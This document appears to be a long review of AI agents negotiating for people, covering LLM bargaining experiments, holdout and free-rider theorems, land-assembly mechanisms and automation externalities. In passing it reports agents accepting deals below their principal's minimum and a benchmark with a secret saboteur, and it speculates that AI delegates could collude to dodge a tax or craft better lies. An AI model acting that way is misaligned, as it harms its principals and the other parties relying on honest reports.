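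Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups, so they did not measure how a generous language model would fare against a person or a tougher program, but they warn that such opponents could exploit it. Both language models date from 2024, and today's stronger models may concede less. The game is also a market in which each trade involves two players and leaves the third player's chips unchanged, so it doesn't show whether three agents could agree on one outcome for all of them.

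*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested joint decisions more directly. Six simulated parties, including a mayor, a union and an environmental group, had to agree on five issues about a new sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible packages were acceptable to all six. Agents running on GPT-4.1 ended with one of those three in 37% of 500 runs. In 97% of runs, a party proposed a workable package at some point, but only 76% of runs ended with one that satisfied at least five parties, including the two with a veto.

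The success rate rose to 62% when every agent also kept a statistical estimate of what the others wanted and updated it after each offer and remark. Asking the language models to guess these preferences themselves lowered the rate to 32%. The statistical method assumes that the parties' remarks are broadly truthful, but real negotiators have reasons to mislead each other.

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested AI models in negotiations that included a dishonest party. Five parties negotiated the terms of a project, and a package needed four votes to pass. One party secretly wanted no agreement, so the other four usually all had to vote in favour. Every negotiation included a package that met the minimum requirements of all four. They tested some models with "reasoning", in which the model works through the problem before it answers, and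 some without.

| Model | Games that ended in a deal | Deals in which a party accepted less than its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast, with reasoning | 41.5% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, with reasoning | 47% | 0% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, without reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, with reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, without reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |

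The last row shows a 99.5% agreement rate, but in about two thirds of those deals, a party accepted terms worse for it than no deal. The results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash support the bargaining answer much better, because the model nearly always reached a deal and almost never accepted less than its principal's minimum.

Grok and Gemini did worse partly because they misjudged the vote. Sarker and colleagues had agents rate one another after each game, and by the fifth game most could identify the saboteur. But the ratings alone did not significantly increase the number of deals. Some honest agents still voted against a package that suited them because they expected the saboteur's refusal to block it, although it could have passed without the saboteur's vote. Explicit advice on how to use the ratings raised Grok's success rate by 9 to 23 percentage points but helped Gemini much less.

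There is little direct evidence on AI agents settling a joint outcome, and this is most of it. The parties were invented, and each agent had a list of scores specifying exactly what its party wanted. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, built further tests from a climate negotiation exercise in which parties make binding commitments one step at a time. They describe this kind of negotiation as understudied, and none of the methods they tried was consistently the best. No published experiment appears to have had AI delegates settle a shared outcome for even a hundred real people, let alone the 10,000 residents in Krier's factory example.

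### Shared resources

More researchers have studied what agents do with a shared resource when they can't make deals about it. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three recent models to write strategies for games that test this, with instructions to be selfish in some strategies and cooperative in others. In one game, each player either keeps a unit of money or puts it into a pot, which the game doubles and shares equally. A contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of four but about 0.03 of it in a group of 64, so contributing costs more in larger groups.

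Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied whichever model and attitude had earned others more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and left everyone badly off. The agents had no way to negotiate, so this experiment confirms the problem of the ten firms but doesn't test the proposed solution. Smarter agents may not cooperate on their own, which makes enforceable deals more important. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so required no sacrifice.

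Delegating can also change how well people cooperate. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (2025), Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues put 460 people into groups of four. Each player had 40 coins, and a group had to contribute 80 coins over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing everything its members had left. Some people chose their own contributions each round. Others programmed a simple delegate that followed fixed rules for responding to the rest of the group.

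When players could choose among five contribution levels, 91% of groups that played for themselves reached the target, compared with about half of the groups that used delegates. Groups with delegates contributed roughly enough on average, but some overshot and others fell short because nobody could correct a delegate during the game. With only three contribution levels, groups with delegates contributed more than groups that played for themselves and succeeded about as often. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, 2021) found that delegating increased cooperation in an earlier version of the game, with groups of six and a 90% risk of loss. Fixed delegates can help people commit, but whether they do depends on the details of the game. A language model could adjust during the game, which might prevent missed targets but might also weaken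 the commitment.

People may also tell an agent to act differently from how they would act themselves. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) gives the first results of a larger study by Inês Terrucha and Nils Köbis. Participants controlled their agents by writing the rules or instructions, setting the goals or choosing the training data. Delegating made people more generous in the game where they only decided how much to give someone else, but less cooperative in the other three games, where the outcome also depended on what the other player did.

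### Judging your own delegate

In Project Deal, people represented by Haiku, the weaker model, got worse prices than people represented by Opus but did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku.

Participants did little better when they compared whole sets of purchases and sales. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had got them and 11 preferred what Haiku had, a split that could easily arise by chance. The sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus, and someone might sensibly prefer a set with worse prices but items they liked more. Still, Anthropic could measure the price gap only because it ran the same market four times, while a real customer sees one result.

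Participants in Project Deal had only partial individual control. They could set a budget and a lowest price, and a receipt would show whether the agent had kept to them. Liang and Xu recommend software that automatically checks a contract for losses before a weak model can sign it. But a check on the limits won't catch an agent that sells a bike for $38 when a better agent would have got $65. The seller has no reason to change the agent or its instructions, because nothing seems to have gone wrong.

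Few clients can assess their lawyers' work, so they rely on reputation, second opinions and professional penalties. Independent testers could similarly help users judge AI delegates by giving rival agents the same task and publishing the results. That should be enough for trade in private goods, where a bad bargain usually costs a few dollars and the buyer can try again with the next purchase.

It would work less well for a shared outcome. Prices for similar bikes give a seller some idea of what a bike is worth, but a family selling a truck operator the right to drive past an asthmatic child's window has no similar prices to go by. If the operator would have paid 50p and the family's delegate settled for 20p, the family would see only that the operator had paid. The operator's delegate would have the 50p limit on record, but revealing it would hurt the operator's bargaining position.

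## Holdouts and private information

The truck operator's 50p limit is private information, something one party knows and others can't check. People have a reason to hide such limits even when negotiation is free, so some worthwhile deals fail. Two parties usually lose little this way. The losses grow when a deal needs many people's consent, because any of them can become a holdout, a party that withholds consent to get a higher price.

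### Two parties and one price

Suppose a collector would pay up to $80 for a painting and knows only that the owner's minimum price is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100. An offer of $80 would succeed whenever a deal is possible, but the collector would gain nothing. An offer of $40 succeeds half as often but earns the collector $40 when it does, which gives the highest average profit. Owners whose minimum is between $40 and $80 refuse, so half of the worthwhile deals fail, and a cleverer AI agent with the same information would not change this because it would make the same offer.

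A mediator like the one Forethought describes could try to remove each side's reason to lie. Suppose the owner's minimum is $60 and the collector's limit is $100. If either side's report affects its own price, that side has a reason to misstate it. The mediator could avoid this by charging the collector the owner's minimum, $60, and paying the owner the collector's limit, $100. Neither can then gain by lying, but the mediator loses $40, which is the entire benefit of the trade.

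In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile trade between a buyer and a seller if both are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. The theorem applies when the two can't be sure in advance that a deal exists and their private values are independent, so that knowing one gives no clue to the other.

The loss can be modest. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, the best possible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. It still captures 84% of the possible gains, because the trades it misses are the least valuable ones.

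### The developer and the homeowners

In Krier's example, a developer who wants to put up an ugly building needs every homeowner's consent. Krier expects the project to go ahead only if the developer values the site more than the residents value the neighbourhood as it is.

Suppose the site is worth $600,000 to the developer for each home on it. Each owner's minimum price is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1 million, independently of the neighbours'. These minimums average $500,000, so in a large group their total will almost surely be less than the developer would pay, and the project will be efficient. But if the developer offers $600,000 per home, each owner accepts with probability 0.6, so the probability that all *n* owners accept is 0.6ⁿ, which is 36% for two owners and 0.6% for ten.

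Paying different owners different amounts might help the developer, but it can also give owners a reason to exaggerate how much they need. Suppose there are 1,000 owners, and the software pays them whatever they ask as long as the total fits the developer's budget of $600 million. An owner who would accept $300,000 could ask for $900,000. The extra $600,000 is only 0.1% of the budget, so it would hardly affect the chance of a deal, and the owner would keep it if the deal went through. To make honesty worthwhile, the software would have to pay this owner about as much as exaggerating would bring, which is close to $1 million. It would have to do the same for every other owner, but the developer has only $600,000 for each.

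Getting owners to be honest about their minimum prices costs the developer money. If the developer raises its offer to one owner slightly, it is a little more likely to buy the home, but it also pays more whenever the owner would have accepted the lower offer. When minimum prices are spread evenly from zero upwards, these extra payments equal the price of the additional purchases, so an owner with a minimum of *c* effectively costs the developer 2*c*. The average owner therefore costs $1 million instead of $500,000. For the developer to break even, the owners' true minimums must average no more than $300,000 across the projects that go ahead, and large groups almost never have an average that low.

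| Owners | Chance that the project is efficient | Chance that all accept $600,000 | Highest success rate of any voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 36% | 40.5% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Practically zero | Practically zero |

The last column assumes a developer who is content to break even and a scheme designed to approve as many projects as possible. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved in general that if everyone must agree, and their values are private and independent, the chance of agreeing to an efficient project goes to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, the project almost never goes ahead even though everyone knows from the start that it is efficient.

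Giving the legal right to the other side doesn't help. Neeman (1999), in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information*, explains why with a factory much like Krier's. If residents have a right to clean air, each has a reason to exaggerate the harm to get more compensation, and the factory can't afford the total. If the factory has a right to pollute, the residents must pay it to stop, and each has a reason to understate the harm to pay less. As the town grows, one resident's report has less effect on the outcome, but honesty still costs that resident as much money. Krier's 10,000 residents would each still gain by misreporting to their coalition, however fast they formed it.

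### Does honesty pay in Krier's club?

In the bargaining club that Krier proposes, each homeowner privately enters the minimum they would accept, and the software combines these into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. He argues that homeowners then do best by being honest, because exaggerating could prevent the deal, and everyone gets a "common clearing price" that does not rise with the minimum they enter. Whether he is right depends on how the club sets that price.

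If the club fixes the price in advance, Krier is right about honesty, because an owner who exaggerates can only lose a sale they would have welcomed. But the deal still fails if any owner's true minimum is above the price, so a club of ten that asks for $600,000 each succeeds only 0.6% of the time.

If the price depends on the minimums that owners report, an owner can gain by exaggerating. Suppose three owners would accept $300,000, $400,000 and $500,000, and the developer would pay up to $1.8 million in total. The lowest common price that all three would accept is $500,000. If the third owner reports $600,000 instead, the total rises to $1.8 million, which the developer would still pay, and each owner gets an extra $100,000. In a large club, most owners would have little reason to exaggerate because few of them would set the price. But even if everyone reports honestly, the highest minimum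 among 100 owners averages $990,000, and the club would have to demand that much for each of them.

The club could instead pay each owner a different amount. *Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly* (Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro, 2016) tested both kinds of payment in a laboratory on groups of nine sellers. A computer made one bid for all nine properties. Under the first rule, each seller had a fixed share of the bid, and the sale went through only if all nine found their share acceptable. Under the second, the sale went through if the bid covered the sum of the sellers' stated minimums. Each seller then got their stated minimum plus a ninth of what was left of the bid, so a seller who raised their stated minimum by $9 got $8 more if the sale still went through.

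With fixed shares, about 5% of participants or fewer consistently exaggerated their minimums, but the groups captured only 45% of the possible gains. When payment depended on the reported minimums, 58% consistently exaggerated, yet the groups captured 80%. Bids averaged twice the sellers' combined minimums, so a deal could still go through despite considerable exaggeration. If a developer could offer less above those minimums, smaller exaggerations could block a deal.

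Fixed shares work better if they match what the owners need. Grossman and colleagues give the example of a bid of 12 to two owners whose minimums are 8 and 2. Equal shares of 6 lose the sale, but shares of four fifths and one fifth save it. A delegate's estimates of what different owners need might therefore improve the shares, provided owners can't influence the estimates. A later paper, *Second-best mechanisms for land assembly and hold-out problems* (Grossman, Pincus and colleagues, 2019), describes the least wasteful schemes that are self-financing, fully protect owners and give them no reason to lie. Even these schemes lose some efficient sales.

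### A tax on stated prices

Krier would discourage exaggeration with a "Harberger-style tax", under which people regularly pay a percentage of the price they declare. An owner who tried to block a development by declaring that a house is worth $10 million would pay tax on $10 million. The usual version also requires owners to sell at the price they declare, which discourages them from declaring too little. Krier doesn't mention this requirement when he describes the tax.

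The tax encourages owners to declare their true value only if its rate equals the chance of a sale. Suppose there is a 5% chance that somebody will buy a house at its declared price this year. Declaring an extra $1,000 then brings the owner another $50 on average. A 5% tax takes all $50, so the owner gains nothing by exaggerating. A 1% tax takes only $10, so the owner should exaggerate, while a 10% tax takes $100, so the owner should declare too little. The right rate would therefore have to differ from street to street and jump when a developer arrived.

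*Land Assembly without Eminent Domain* (DeSantis, McCarter and Winn, 2018) designed a tax on this principle and tested it with groups of four sellers. If a typical group declared honestly, the chance of a sale was about 79%, so the tax had to take 79 cents of each extra dollar a seller declared. The researchers returned the revenue to participants in other groups. In ordinary negotiations without the tax, buyers assembled all four properties in only 50% of the cases where that was efficient.

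With the tax, 94.2% of sellers declared more than their property was worth to them, but buyers still succeeded in 83.3% of the efficient cases. The groups also captured 92.3% of the possible gains, compared with 41.1% in ordinary negotiation. Sellers typically exaggerated by about $42,000, which most projects could absorb. There was also only one round, and the buyer was a computer, so impatience played no part. Krier's tax may therefore be useful even though it did not make people honest.

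AI delegates might undermine this mechanism by helping sellers avoid its tax. In the experiment, a seller's tax fell when the neighbours declared higher prices. If each of the four sellers had declared a price equal to a third of the most the buyer could possibly pay, none would have owed any tax and all would have kept their property. Sellers could chat before declaring, but sellers in only one of the thirty groups noticed that they could avoid the tax entirely. Capable AI delegates would probably notice this at once.

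DeSantis and colleagues also tested a simpler tax, based on the highest offer an owner had refused. About as many sellers held out, but for roughly half as much money, and buyers assembled 79.2% of the efficient projects. Total gains did not rise by a statistically significant amount, because most of the extra projects were less valuable.

Krier would also make any coalition that vetoes a project compensate the people the veto hurts, such as tenants who would face higher rents. But those people would have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Homeowners would also no longer be free to refuse, since saying no could cost them money.

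### How often people fail to agree in the laboratory

Earlier experiments produced fewer failures. DeSantis and colleagues review land-assembly studies without compulsory purchase and report failure rates from zero to 59.4%, with an average of 9.8%. The studies differ in their rules as well as their numbers of sellers, so they don't show how the number of sellers alone affects the failure rate. *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl* (Swope, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) varied the number of sellers from one to four and found that buyers earned less as the number rose.

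The rules explain much of the difference. *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game* (Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, 2009) found that people bargained more aggressively at first when they had several rounds, but nearly all of them eventually reached a deal. *Holdout* (Collins and Isaac, 2012) found large losses and studied contingent contracts as a remedy. These contracts bind the buyer only if every necessary seller agrees. In the ordinary negotiations of DeSantis and colleagues, buyers had to pay the sellers who accepted even if another seller refused, and they lost money 63% of the time. AI delegates could draft contingent contracts at almost no cost.

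A buyer can also promise sellers a bonus for agreeing, paid only if too few others agree. *Breaking Ground* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), by one of the researchers who tested this idea, reports that by the second half of the sessions, owners agreed to 35% more sales and groups reached the required number nearly twice as often. The bonus helps when owners would accept the price but hope that others will sell first. It helps less when an owner really wants more than the developer can pay, which is why the large groups in the table fail.

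### Ways out and what they cost

Most ways around Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem give up one of its assumptions. The simplest is to drop unanimity. If 100 owners vote on the developer's offer of $600,000 each, a majority will accept about 97% of the time. But around 40 owners would have wanted more, and the majority forces them to sell at an average loss of $200,000 each. The other 60 gain an average of $300,000 each, so the group gains overall, but nobody compensates the owners who lose.

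Grossman and colleagues tested a similar rule. When only five of the nine sellers had to accept, the groups captured 98% of the possible gains, while the sellers who got too little lost the equivalent of 7% of those gains. The experiment was small, and chance affected the results. In simulations, a rule requiring eight acceptances captured 79% of the possible gains, but in the experiment it captured only 15%.

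Majority rule also needs some way to bind people who would prefer to stay out. When any one seller could end the deal by first refusing to take part, the share of gains captured under the five-of-nine rule fell from 98% to 42%. *Expropriation power in private dealings* (2023) examines a real use of such rules, in the collective sale of apartment buildings, and proves that requiring less than unanimous consent removes holdouts altogether if the parties are patient enough.

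Some shared goods can be funded another way, by charging a fee and keeping out people who don't pay. Suppose a park costs $24 for each resident of a town, and residents value it at anything from $0 to $100, with every value equally likely. A $40 entry fee attracts 60% of them and covers the cost. Nobody can gain by lying, since each person either pays or stays away. *Efficient Mechanisms for Public Goods with Use Exclusions* (Norman, 2002) shows that a fixed fee like this is close to the best voluntary scheme in a large group. The fee shuts out the other 40%, who would have enjoyed the park at no extra cost to anyone. A fee can't help with the factory's smoke, because nobody can keep people who don't pay from breathing the cleaner air.

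Large groups can also pay for things whose cost grows slowly with group size. In *Strength in Numbers*, Xi and Xie (2021) note that Mailath and Postlewaite assume a cost that rises in proportion to the group. If the cost rises more slowly than roughly the square root of group size, Xi and Xie's schemes come close to full efficiency. Free software might qualify, because writing it for a million users costs about as much as writing it for a thousand. Compensation for pollution does not qualify, because each additional resident must be compensated too.

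Neighbours' values are often linked. In *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, Pesendorfer (1998) gives the example that scientific findings about gases that damage the ozone layer would change many people's views of a polluting plant at once. A mediator who has read everyone else's report can therefore estimate the last person's harm better than any resident could. Pesendorfer proves that a large group can reach the efficient decision this way, even when everyone must consent.

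In the simplest version, though, a resident who reports serious harm gets paid only if every other resident reports it too. Someone who suffers little harm thinks this very unlikely, so they have almost no reason to lie. A resident who does suffer serious harm gets fair compensation on average, but only as a tiny chance of an enormous sum. Few families with an asthmatic child would want a delegate to accept such a lottery for them. The scheme also balances its budget only on average, so somebody would have to cover the enormous bill when the payments came due.

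Neeman proposes dividing the legal right between the factory and the residents. The factory may pollute up to a certain level but needs the residents' consent to go further. A resident might then either be paid to accept more smoke or pay for less, and so no longer has a clear reason to lie in one direction. Under some conditions, a mediator can then find the efficient level of pollution without forcing anyone to agree. Under others, an arbitrator must impose the result, but little coercion is needed if the rights are chosen well.

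Lawmakers need a rough estimate of how much people value clean air and production before they can divide the right well. An estimate is enough because a range of divisions can work. Dividing the right works better for smoke than for the developer in Krier's example, because a factory can run at half capacity but half an apartment building is of little use. Krier leaves the choice of legal rights to politics, but in Neeman's account that choice also determines whether the bargaining can succeed.

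### Do the theorems matter in practice?

Readers of Forethought's designs raised this question online. Forethought had hoped for a system in which people rarely gain by lying. One reader objected that, under the theorems, any honest scheme must waste some minimum amount of value, so designers might as well make honesty fully worthwhile and accept the loss. Someone pointed out in reply that the theorems assume perfectly rational players. Real people might not bother to look for the best lie if it were too hard to work out.

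Human negotiators may be more honest than the bargaining theorems assume. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* cites experiments in which a buyer and a seller talked face to face and captured almost all the possible gains. One explanation is that people dislike lying to someone they can see. That reluctance may not carry over to a homeowner who types a number into an app. AI delegates can also work out better lies than their principals could.

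Others in the discussion thought that reputation and repeated dealing could help. If future partners could look up a homeowner's past claims, demanding an absurd price might hurt the homeowner in later negotiations. The reader who had raised the objection noted that people also value their privacy and businesses rarely reveal how they negotiated. Another participant passed on a claim that the losses are small in practice, but the supporting paper assumed that each side had only a few possible values, while real people's values can fall almost anywhere.

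AI might help more by making private values verifiable. *LLMs as Trusted Mediators* describes an AI mediator that runs on hardware its owner can't see inside. Each party can get cryptographic proof that the right program is running. This would make people more willing to share their true limits, but it wouldn't prove that the limits they enter are true.

Where records exist, the mediator could use them to estimate the truck's detour cost from maps and fuel prices, and the developer's profit from its accounts. But in the worked example, everyone knew the site was worth $600,000 per home to the developer, and the deal still failed because the owners' minimum prices were private. Records don't show the least a family would accept to leave its home. The best evidence might be months of conversations between the family and its delegate, but if people knew a mediator would read these, they would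 have a reason to complain more to their delegates.

Shared knowledge might not be enough either. In one version of Grossman and colleagues' experiment, all nine sellers knew the bid and one another's true minimums, but they could still state any minimum they liked, and their payments still depended on what they stated. The groups captured 79% of the possible gains, about the same as when the values were private. A mediator would therefore have to base payments on verified values instead of the owners' claims, and the owners would have to accept how it divides the surplus.

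## Staying out of the agreement

Suppose a mediator could verify what a deal was worth to everybody, so nobody gained by exaggerating, and a court would enforce every contract. Large agreements could still fail because nobody has to join them. A free rider stays out of an agreement but enjoys its benefits. Unlike a holdout, who refuses to sign in order to get a better price, a free rider hopes the others will go ahead without it. In the pollution example, the tenth firm did best by polluting while the other nine kept their pact.

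### Who turns up

Accounts of Coasean bargaining usually start with everyone already bargaining. In *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, the economists Dixit and Olson (1997) objected that voluntary bargaining has two stages. Each person first decides whether to take part, and those who do then bargain with one another and reach the best deal available to them.

Suppose a $4,500 flood pump would protect ten households, and each values that protection at $1,000. At least five must share the cost, because four would have to pay $1,125 each, more than the protection is worth to them. If exactly five share it, each pays $900 and gains $100, while the five that stay out gain $1,000 each.

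Economists call a set of choices an equilibrium if nobody could do better by changing only their own. One equilibrium is for exactly five households to turn up, since any of them who left would lose the pump. This outcome is efficient because the pump gets bought. Another equilibrium is for nobody to turn up, since one household can achieve nothing alone. The households have no obvious way to decide which five should pay. If all ten decide at random whether to turn up, each with the same odds, the only equilibrium in which anyone might come has each household turning up about 11% of the time. They then buy the pump about once in 400 tries. Dixit and Olson likewise found outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient.

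The households that turn up could instead refuse to buy the pump until all ten come, and meet again if somebody is missing. Each would then pay $450. But if nine are present, they can buy the pump immediately for $500 each, so waiting for the tenth saves each of them only $50. If they would rather pay the extra $50 than spend time on another meeting and risk a flood before it, they will go ahead. The tenth household can predict this, so it stays at home and saves $450.

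If a town's 1,000 households were to split the cost of a $450,000 pump equally, waiting for the last household to join would save each of the others only 45 cents. Dixit and Olson conclude that even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium, and they outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. AI delegates could hold another meeting for less than 45 cents per household, but the households would also risk a flood while they waited.

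Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had people play the two-stage game in a laboratory. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but free riding did less damage than Dixit and Olson had predicted, especially in larger groups. Hong and Lim also let people talk before deciding whether to take part, but this nonbinding "cheap talk" did little to help groups coordinate on the efficient outcome.

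A more recent experiment is less encouraging about large groups. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), Detemple and Kosfeld let players commit themselves to paying into a common fund that benefited everyone, including players who had not committed. Earlier studies had found that small groups benefited from this option, but groups of eight or twelve, unlike groups of four, almost never set up such an arrangement in this experiment. The two experiments used different games, so their results don't strictly conflict. But doing better than a very pessimistic prediction doesn't show much, and neither experiment tested groups anywhere near the size of the 10,000 residents in Krier's factory example.

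### Firms that automate too much

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) find a similar problem in the way companies adopt AI. A firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but the workers it lays off then spend less, both on its own products and on its competitors'. The firm keeps all of the savings but bears only part of the lost sales. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the industry, and both workers and owners end up worse off.

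In the model, *N* identical firms each choose what share α of their tasks to automate. A worker costs *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Each further task is harder to automate, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Those who lose their jobs recover a share η of their lost wages from new work or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* from the industry's sales, and the *N* firms share this loss equally.

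Per unit of firm size, a firm's profit above what it would earn if nobody automated is

*s*α − ℓᾱ − *k*α²/2

where ᾱ is the average share of tasks that the industry automates. A firm acting alone counts only its own part of the lost sales, ℓ/*N*, and automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and choose (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

If only *M* of the *N* firms form a coalition, they count the losses they impose on one another but not on the other firms. Each member then automates more than the joint optimum by ℓ(1 − *M*/*N*)/*k*. The excess disappears only when every firm joins (*M* = *N*). An agreement that includes every party whose actions affect the outcome is called a grand coalition.

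Take ten firms with *w* = *k* = 1, *s* = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.35. These values fit an industry in which AI costs 30% of a wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their wages. Each firm acting alone automates 66.5% of its tasks, although all ten would earn most by stopping at 35%. The formulas give these profits:

| Firms that join | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
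|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| 8 | 0.042 | 0.080 |
| 9 | 0.051 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.061 | |

If all ten firms join, each earns 0.061, about five times the 0.012 it would earn with no agreement. But a firm that stays out while the other nine join earns 0.100. It can count on the nine to go ahead without it, because they still earn 0.051 each, more than they would with no agreement.

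One of those nine could then leave and move from 0.051 to 0.080, and members could keep leaving in the same way as the agreement shrinks. If the firms decide only once whether to join, no agreement with more than three members is stable, and the third member gains nothing by joining. An agreement of three captures only about 12% of the industry's possible gains. The limit of three does not depend on the number of firms, as long as each firm automates some but not all of its tasks.

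Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider the proposal that AI agents bargain for individual workers. Suppose the agents win a severance payment of σ for each task that a firm automates. This makes automation less profitable and gives laid-off workers money to spend. The excess shrinks from ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k* to (ℓ − λσ)(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. In the example, it falls from 0.315 to 0.225 if σ is 0.2. The rest of the harm falls on rival firms, whose remaining employees have nothing to negotiate about with the firm that automated.

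They conclude that bargaining between a firm and its own workers can't remove the excess. This depends partly on how they measure the excess. Firms that must pay severance would jointly prefer to automate less than 35%, so the target falls as the payment rises. If the target stays at 35%, a payment of about 0.33 of a wage per task is enough to reach it, but the workers' agents would have to win that payment from a firm that no longer needs those workers.

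### Are incentives or transaction costs to blame?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the main obstacle to a deal among the firms is incentives, not transaction costs. Even if negotiating cost nothing, each firm would earn more by automating 66.5% of its tasks, whatever the others did, so none could rely on another's promise to stop at 35%.

That is true of non-binding promises. The ten polluting firms were in the same position until their contract added a fine that a court would collect. If all ten automating firms agree to stop at 35%, a firm that goes to 66.5% gains about 0.05, so a penalty larger than that would keep it to its promise. The two economists doubt that rivals could observe how much a firm automates, and add that a firm can't easily reverse automation once it has invested in it. These difficulties may be serious, but Coase counted the cost of checking that people keep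 to a contract as a transaction cost, so the difficulty of observing automation doesn't show that transaction costs are irrelevant.

Enforcement can't solve the whole problem, because a court won't fine a firm for breaking an agreement it never signed. The firms could try a contract that takes effect only if all ten sign. If the other nine have signed, the tenth gets 0.061 by signing and 0.012 by refusing, and can no longer get 0.100. If some other firm hasn't signed, the tenth firm's choice makes no difference, because the contract won't take effect either way. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, and sometimes much better.

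So Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's conclusion is too strong if it also covers binding contracts. Their formula gives no excess when everyone joins, and such a contract gives everyone a reason to join. But the contract works only if the tenth firm believes that the other nine would cancel.

### Would nine firms really cancel?

Once the tenth firm refuses, the original contract lapses. The other nine can then write a new one among themselves and get 0.051 each instead of 0.012. If the tenth firm expects this, it will ignore the threat. A research summary in KAKEN, a Japanese database of publicly funded projects, reports this problem in a model of environmental treaties. Setting a minimum number of members did not increase participation if countries could renegotiate after falling short.

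The nine might still prefer to cancel if they expect the tenth to come back. *Dynamic bargaining with voluntary participation and externalities* (Okada, 2022) gives an example with three players who each have one unit of money. Every unit a player puts into a common fund returns 0.6 to each of the three. Each player ends with 1 if nobody contributes and 1.8 if all three do. If two sign a contract to contribute and the third stays out, the two end with 1.2 each and the free rider with 2.2.

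Staying out seems to benefit the third player only if the talks end there. If they continue, the three could gain another 0.8 in total if the third player contributed. Splitting that gain equally would leave the first two with about 1.47 each and the third with 2.47. But the first two can do better by signing nothing yet and starting again with all three on equal terms, which gives each player 1.8. Their threat not to sign without the third player is therefore believable, and the third player, who gains nothing by waiting, might as well join at the start.

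Okada proves that an efficient equilibrium of this kind exists whenever the chance of the talks ending for good after a round is small enough. For the ten automating firms, that chance has to be below one in nine. If nine firms sign and later bring in the tenth, splitting the remaining gain equally, each of the nine gets about 0.056. If they cancel and start again, each gets 0.061, but only 0.012 if the talks collapse. For an industry of *N* firms, the limit is one in *N* − 1. A larger group gains less by waiting for its last member, as with the households and the flood pump.

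AI delegates could help a great deal here by bargaining faster. Okada shows that the chance of collapse can also represent the cost of delay, if the parties keep the current arrangement until the next round. If the firms discount future profits by 5% a year, the threat to cancel is believable in an industry of up to about 20 firms with one round of talks a year, and up to about 7,000 with one round a day. Faster bargaining didn't help the developer who didn't know the homeowners' minimum prices, but it could make a large group willing to wait for a free rider to join.

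*Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada, 2022) attributes pessimistic results about climate treaties to models in which countries decide only once whether to join. If countries can keep negotiating and are patient enough, all of them may join immediately. Less patient countries join over several rounds. *Voluntary participation in a negotiation on providing public goods and renegotiation opportunities* (Hirai and Shinohara, 2024) also finds that many people may take part when participants can later renegotiate with those who stayed out.

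Okada's results assume that the parties know what each outcome is worth to everyone and that a court or something similar enforces their contracts. Somebody also has to turn up first, because it is always an equilibrium for nobody to come. If members can leave after joining, an efficient agreement is still possible, but the parties may instead keep renewing one that leaves many of them out. In an earlier paper, *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining*, Okada warned that renegotiation can reward a few parties for forming a small coalition first and making the others pay to join.

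### Walking away for good

In Okada's main model, an outsider can always return to the talks, and the others know it. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011) argue in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* that voluntary bargaining should also include the right to leave and stay away until the others have acted. They use the example of two families on an island without electricity to show what can go wrong.

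The families can buy either a high-quality cable, which costs 32 and is worth 24 to each of them, or a low-quality cable, which costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. The high-quality cable gives them the larger joint gain, and if they split it equally, each ends up 8 better off. If family A leaves before they agree on anything, family B has to pay for a cable alone, although it can sell A access afterwards for half of what access is worth to A.

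| Cable that family B buys | Worth to B | Price | Payment from A | B's gain | A's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 24 | 32 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
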